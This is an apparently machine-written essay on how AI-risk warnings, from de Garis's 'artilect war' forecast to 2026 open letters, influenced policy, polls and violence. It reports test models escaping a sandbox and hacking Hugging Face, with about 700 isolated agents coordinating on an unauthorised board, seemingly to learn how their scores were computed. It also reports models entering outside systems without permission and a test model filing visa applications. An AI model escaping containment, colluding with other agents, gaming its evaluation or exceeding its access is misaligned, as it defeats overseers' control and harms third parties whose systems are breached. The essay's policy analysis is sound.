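He also reported that most people were highly ambivalent, as he was. Ambivalent people might split 50/50 because each leans slightly one way, but people with such slight preferences seldom kill each other over them. A bitter conflict needs people who are sure they are right, and a yes-or-no vote cannot show how many of those there were.

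He did not say how large the audiences were or how many votes he had held. If forty people decided by tossing coins, the result would be at least as lopsided as 60/40 about a quarter of the time, so the differences he saw between audiences may have been chance. In the question, he also called the machines "godlike" and mentioned extermination, but did not say when they might arrive or what good they might do. He did not ask whether the issue would change anyone's vote in an election, which a party would need to know.

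### Whether a ban could hold

De Garis doubted that governments could agree to ban artilects, though a ban would be the obvious way to avoid the war. In 1990 he expected military powers to keep funding artilect research in case a rival built smarter robot soldiers, unless a world government was strong enough to stop them. In 2008 he named the United States and China as the rivals.

Yet his 2008 forecast includes a world government by mid-century, which the Terrans take over by force. By his earlier reasoning, that government could have banned artilects and removed the military reason for building them. Perhaps it would be too weak to enforce a ban, or too friendly to the Cosmists to want one, but he did not say.

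Vinge argued that prohibition would not stop superintelligence. Even if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He also thought competition would favour machines without safety rules, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable.

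Others reached similar conclusions. lukeprog quotes Cade, who wrote in 1966 that the major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that already had. Good later came to agree. He began a famous 1965 paper by saying that man's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote for a computing award in 1998, when he was 82. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction" and thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

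Good had asked in 1970 for an association to discuss the dangers, but he left his gloomiest opinion in a note among his papers. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Good's assistant knew it existed.

All these arguments share a difficulty. A government races because it expects to gain by winning. If it believes the machine will take over whoever builds it, it has nothing to gain and should be relieved when its rival stops. In Cade's version, the nation that wins the race has already given up control to its own machine. Vinge has a better answer because he was writing about every advance, not just the last one. A government can be terrified of superintelligence and still want next year's slightly better automation. If no single step looks like the forbidden one, it may reach superintelligence through a series of steps that each seemed worth taking.

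To enforce a ban, inspectors must be able to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Bill Joy faced this problem in 2000, when he proposed giving up some technologies by agreement. He wrote that checking such an agreement would be difficult but not impossible, and that the difficulty would depend on how hard it was to make this distinction. With nuclear weapons it had been fairly easy, because civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and instruments could measure radioactivity. Even so, governments never adopted the 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons.

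Joy admitted that robotics and genetic engineering would be harder. Companies rather than national laboratories were developing them, and the same work could serve commercial and military purposes. Inspectors would have to search computer networks as well as buildings, on a scale nobody had tried. Since companies would resist showing their secrets to outsiders, he suggested new legal protection for intellectual property so that they could allow inspections without losing their work to competitors.

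The Register (2000) found this suggestion interesting but doubted that the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, was a practical model for the inspections. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable, and he preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. But overseers also have to tell acceptable work from dangerous work, and a company that would break a ban to stay ahead might ignore a guideline for the same reason.

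Vinge's essay did not consider inspection, and Joy did not fully answer Vinge's point about motives. Governments break agreements partly because they fear a rival is secretly ahead and partly because they want to be ahead themselves. Good inspections could remove the fear, but a government that wanted to be ahead would still have a reason to cheat.

### A forecast that could help cause the war

Anders Sandberg had a point when he complained in June 2000, in the email thread *Re: Hugo de Garis*, that this "very cartoonish" picture might make the conflict worse. In de Garis's forecast, the Terrans strike because they think time is running out, and the Cosmists arm because they expect the Terrans to strike. A war could start without either side wanting one if each believed the other was preparing for it, and anyone who took the forecast seriously would have a reason to believe that.

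De Garis meant his warning to give people a choice, and nobody has shown that it made a war more or less likely. In 2001 he predicted that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. It wasn't, so for a long time too few people knew of his forecast of war for it to cause or prevent one.

Bryan Moss went further than Sandberg, writing in the same thread that the vision of a war killing billions did nothing to address the philosophical questions AI raised. It disturbed him that anyone would regard a more capable intelligence the way they regard nuclear weapons, and he asked whether feeling threatened by another person's capabilities could ever be a legitimate concern. It often is, for instance when the other person commands an army, but Moss had noticed a gap in the forecast. De Garis described at length how people would fight over artilects but said much less about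 what artilects might want.

Brian Atkins asked how anyone could debate AI when nobody could know whether the first one would kill everybody. He thought people could still discuss how much of the risk they could manage, how it compared with the risks of not building AI, and who they would prefer to build it first. These questions would divide the Cosmists, who favored building AI. An American general and a Chinese general could both vote in favor at the end of a talk by de Garis and still disagree on all three questions.

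De Garis wrote as if a single question would divide voters, but voters usually care about several at once. A nurse might want AI to find new drugs, oppose its use in weapons, and choose a party for its policy on rents. Existing parties also tend to take up a new issue before new parties can form around it. Even de Garis did not fit his own categories. When he asked in 2001 whether he was a Cosmist or a Terran, he answered that he was both.

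In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid criticised this style of prediction as technological determinism, the belief that one can predict the future of society from the future of a technology. Their example was R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would provide cheap power for every home and produce a society without classes, cities or nations. Like de Garis, Langer began with an invention and predicted its political effects as if nobody would intervene.

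The debate over genetically modified crops, Brown and Duguid's other example, moved from what engineers could do to what they should do. Protesters destroyed property in a few cases, but the dispute did not lead to war. De Garis would answer that nobody expected these crops to cause human extinction, and that higher stakes produce stronger passions. That may be true of people who are convinced of the danger, but many others will judge AI by the products they use. People whose household robots clean well are unlikely to support a purge.

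People can also support building artilects without expecting war. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel helped edit the conference proceedings in which de Garis published his 2008 forecast. Goertzel published his own Cosmist manifesto two years later and has been more optimistic than de Garis about where such machines will lead.

By 2026 de Garis had hardly changed his mind. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises his interview with Roman Yampolskiy, who has written several books on the dangers of AI. De Garis still felt torn between the two camps and thought the question of whether to build artilects might define the century's politics. He doubted that people could guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves. But current AI systems impressed him, and he treated them almost as intellectual companions.

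## What public warnings did to politics and policy

AI researchers have been issuing large public warnings since 2015, so people can now check what those warnings achieved. An official citing an open letter, or a government doing the particular thing its signatories asked for, is better evidence of influence than a law or summit that merely follows the letter. The timing alone proves little, because officials may have planned the law or summit already or may be reacting to something else.

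### The 2015 letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on AI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who signed it, describes it in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* Other signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the president of the AAAI and the founders of DeepMind. They called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial to people. An attached list of priorities ranged from increasing the economic benefits of AI to verifying the formal properties of future systems.

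Musk gave the institute $10 million for the research that month, and by July it had chosen 37 projects to fund. The letter may not have prompted his donation, since it grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico that he had attended.

Governments did much less. The Obama White House considered the subject in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its technology committee agreed with most private experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

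### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Stuart Russell, Musk and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

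No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter. Musk registered a new AI company the same month he signed it.

The letter had a clearer effect in Brussels, though the signatories did not get the moratorium. In April a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to it by name. They found parts of it alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and asked for a world summit.

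On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio signed it alongside Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The statement contained no policy proposal, which made it easy to sign but also let any government claim to have acted on it.

Governments did more after this statement than after either letter. In September Ursula von der Leyen read the statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament. On 30 October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. That week 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

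Von der Leyen's speech is direct evidence that the statement reached the top of a government. Its influence on the American and British governments is harder to establish, because both were already at work on AI before it appeared. Biden's staff had called in the companies' chief executives on 4 May, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met three of them on 24 May. ChatGPT had also made ministers familiar with AI. The statement probably changed how leaders described the danger more than it changed their plans.

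These gains were also easy for a later government to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists this among his achievements and calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful."

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

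No government adopted the prohibition. In December, Trump signed an order against differing state laws on AI, which the White House calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." The signatories wanted nearly the opposite, though nothing suggests he was responding to them.

Some legislators moved towards the idea. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the following September, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted recent attempts to pass laws that would suspend AI progress until federal oversight existed. These attempts began before Coxon spoke, so he cannot have caused them. The 2025 statement may have helped, but by then several other things had made AI unpopular.

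### The July break-in and the staff statements

The American government had also begun to take an interest in frontier AI before the events of the summer. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a system for giving national security agencies early access to the AI models that were best at hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could decline to take part and the government could not block a release. The rules of the review were confidential. In September a group of policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish them.

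In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each model can run as many separate agents at once. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers.

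*Pacing the Frontier*, that month's staff statement, appeared a week after the disclosure, as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the final count was 1,171. The signatories asked for an international effort that would build on "work already underway" to monitor new models. OpenAI told reporters it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist for AI had signed.

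The staff who spoke out in September asked for more, and some said they feared extinction. Their warnings reached people far from the industry. The News International's *Why AI researchers are suddenly warning about humanity’s future* (2026) describes a newspaper column in which the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones compared the mood to waiting for a Category 6 hurricane. In May he had expected AI to keep growing for another two years.

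### What the White House agreed with the companies

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train or release frontier models. The companies set no dates until they met with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed to.

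| Layer | Purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including hacking, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor | Assess the controls from outside | Hire one by 31 December |
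| Committee of the board | Oversee the other three layers | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and a company that chooses its own auditor has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

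The best argument that the September warnings caused the accord is that, after Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, and an external auditor then became the accord's third layer. Coxon may have embarrassed the executives into making the offer, and the White House may have turned it into a common standard.

The rest of the accord is easier to explain by the incidents. One commitment is to make sure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had by then reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures in testing. The accord does not mention slowing down, or the tools for a slowdown that the staff had asked for in July. The staff had asked the US government to support an international effort, but six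 days before the signing, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a law firm's briefing.

The task force's early work followed the same pattern. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that it first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This specific problem drew a quicker response than the 1,171 signatures did.

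On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, some staff had warned only their employer, and their warnings seem to have achieved even less than the public ones, which achieved little.

By December Trump was using some of the language of caution. While explaining why he liked the name, he said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that," Giella reports.

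### Congress, Paris and the United Nations

Members of Congress proposed going further than the president. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

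- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to others by acting in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

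The last of these powers is the closest any American proposal comes to what the July signatories wanted. The drafters may not have taken the idea from them, but few people in Congress discussed the speed of AI research before the companies' own employees did. Only one Republican supported the draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI automates its own research in 2027, as some people expect, the regulator would begin work after the event it is meant to control.

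Governments abroad tried twice more to reach an agreement in November. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to have outsiders test their models "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement to share alerts is useful even without them, but an agreement to slow down would not be, because those that stayed out could carry on.

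Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight. The remarks quoted in Al Jazeera's report include no binding measures. Kratsios had just told the Security Council that the United States, one of the two leading AI powers, opposed new structures of this kind.

### What voters thought

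Polls find much more support for caution than the governments' record suggests, though the answers depend on the question. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its 2025 statement, and 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured the fast, unregulated development that the institute described as the status quo.

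The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and its 64 per cent figure combines people who chose "never" with people who chose "until it is proven safe." An engineer at OpenAI could sincerely choose the second answer, but people who chose the first would want her to stop her work. Describing the status quo as unregulated may also have made people less likely to choose it.

Gallup, which had less of a stake in the result, asked people about a trade-off in spring 2025. They could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This is better evidence that people will accept some delay, although "rules for safety and data security" could mean little more than protecting passwords. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, half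 of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Another 38 per cent felt both equally, which is compatible with wanting strict rules.

The public also worries about harms other than extinction. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently," and 61 per cent were concerned about the energy it uses.

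Energy is the question Americans got to vote on. On 3 November 2026, ten states held 41 local ballot measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, most of them proposing restrictions. Voters sided against the industry in nearly every one, and Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Because votes have consequences that poll answers don't, these results are the firmest evidence of what people will do about AI when asked. But residents who voted against a noisy data centre nearby were not necessarily voting against AGI, and a company that loses in one county can try the next.

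### Money and violence

AI companies and their investors became large political donors before the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes state laws it thinks would hold AI back, and an early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards.

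These figures are early and cover only money raised, so they don't show how much was spent or whether it changed any votes. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build AI or invest in it, whereas De Garis imagined a movement of frightened citizens opposing the builders.

The warnings did not deter investors either. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, which Basu describes, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors bought the shares in November in the largest public offering on record.

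There have been threats and some violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of a threat. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco house. Altman wrote that it bounced off and hurt nobody. The same month somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

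All three incidents came before the July break-in and the staff statements, so neither can have provoked them. It is harder to tell whether the earlier warnings did. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone has a motive for violence that someone worried about water use lacks, which was part of Sandberg's old complaint about de Garis. But the Indianapolis attacker's note was about data centres, and a handful of cases is too few to blame on any one argument. Hundreds of thousands of people have also read or signed these warnings without attacking anyone.

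### Which cause explains which policy

The AI policies of 2026 had different causes, and the researchers' warnings mattered more for some than for others. People who ask whether the warnings "worked" often overlook these differences.

The break-in and similar incidents best explain the accord and the task force, given the timing and the accord's language on hacking. The incidents also led California to sue OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because the suit depends on foreseeability, the old warnings now have a legal use that few of the people who made them had in mind. A company will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a harm if its own staff and chief executive had warned of it for years.

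Electricity bills best explain the ballot measures. The September warnings may have added to the dislike of AI companies, but opposition to data centres had already become a majority view in the spring. These local votes may yet restrict the companies more than anything the researchers asked for because, unlike the accord, they are binding.

Worry about jobs explains surprisingly little of the policy. Seven in ten Americans were worried about permanent unemployment, but by Transformer's description, neither the accord nor any of the three bills deals mainly with work. Legislators may be waiting for layoffs to happen. A widespread worry also doesn't become policy until someone proposes one, and the researchers who wrote open letters after 2015 mostly proposed safety measures.

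Rivalry with China helps explain why governments refused to slow AI companies down. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, it can call any slowdown dangerous. The article is a critic's opinion, but it fits the record. The administration accepted audits, which did little to reduce the country's lead, and refused anything that might slow the companies down. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A general dislike of regulation would have produced much the same policy even if China had no AI industry, so the role of rivalry in the refusal is probably overstated.

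The break-in by test software in the summer of 2026 got officials' attention, but the earlier warnings may still have shaped how they understood it. The dates alone cannot show that influence. In 2010 most officials would have treated such a break-in as an ordinary computer crime. By 2026 they had heard for years that AI systems might escape control, and staff at the companies involved were ready to tell them that this was an example. This explanation is plausible but untestable, because nobody can observe how officials would have reacted without the letters.

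### Early predictions against the record

Most of the early predictions had no dates, or dates that have not arrived, so any verdict in 2026 is provisional. De Garis's prediction that people would split almost evenly over whether to build the machines is easier to judge than most, and the polls suggest a less even split. However, the poll questions were about delay and proof of safety, not whether to build the machines at all.

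| Prediction | Record to early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Political parties form for and against building AGI (de Garis) | Rival campaign funds exist, but no major party has formed around the issue, and the 2025 statement drew signatures from left and right | Not |
| The public splits almost evenly (de Garis) | Large American majorities favour rules or delay; 5 per cent chose fast, unregulated development | Not |
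| Rivalry blocks any ban (de Garis, Vinge, Good) | No ban exists and Washington resists a slowdown, but no major power appears to have offered its rivals a ban, so rivalry has not had to defeat one | Partly |
| Opponents attack AI companies and their leaders (de Garis) | Threats and a few attacks, but no organised campaign | Partly |
| The dispute ends in a world war (de Garis) | Nothing like it, decades before his date | Too early to say |
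| Scientists start the debate and the public takes it up (de Garis) | Researchers wrote the letters; executives and the president shaped the accord; residents led the fight over data centres | Partly |
| Intellectuals oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs (Turing) | Fear for jobs is widespread and not confined to intellectuals, while many of the leading critics build AI themselves | Partly |
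| People push back by protesting, suing and regulating (Brown and Duguid) | Ballot measures, a state lawsuit and three proposals in Congress | Borne out |
| That pushback slows the technology (Brown and Duguid) | Companies are still training larger models, and most of the restrictions are new or not yet law | Too early to say |
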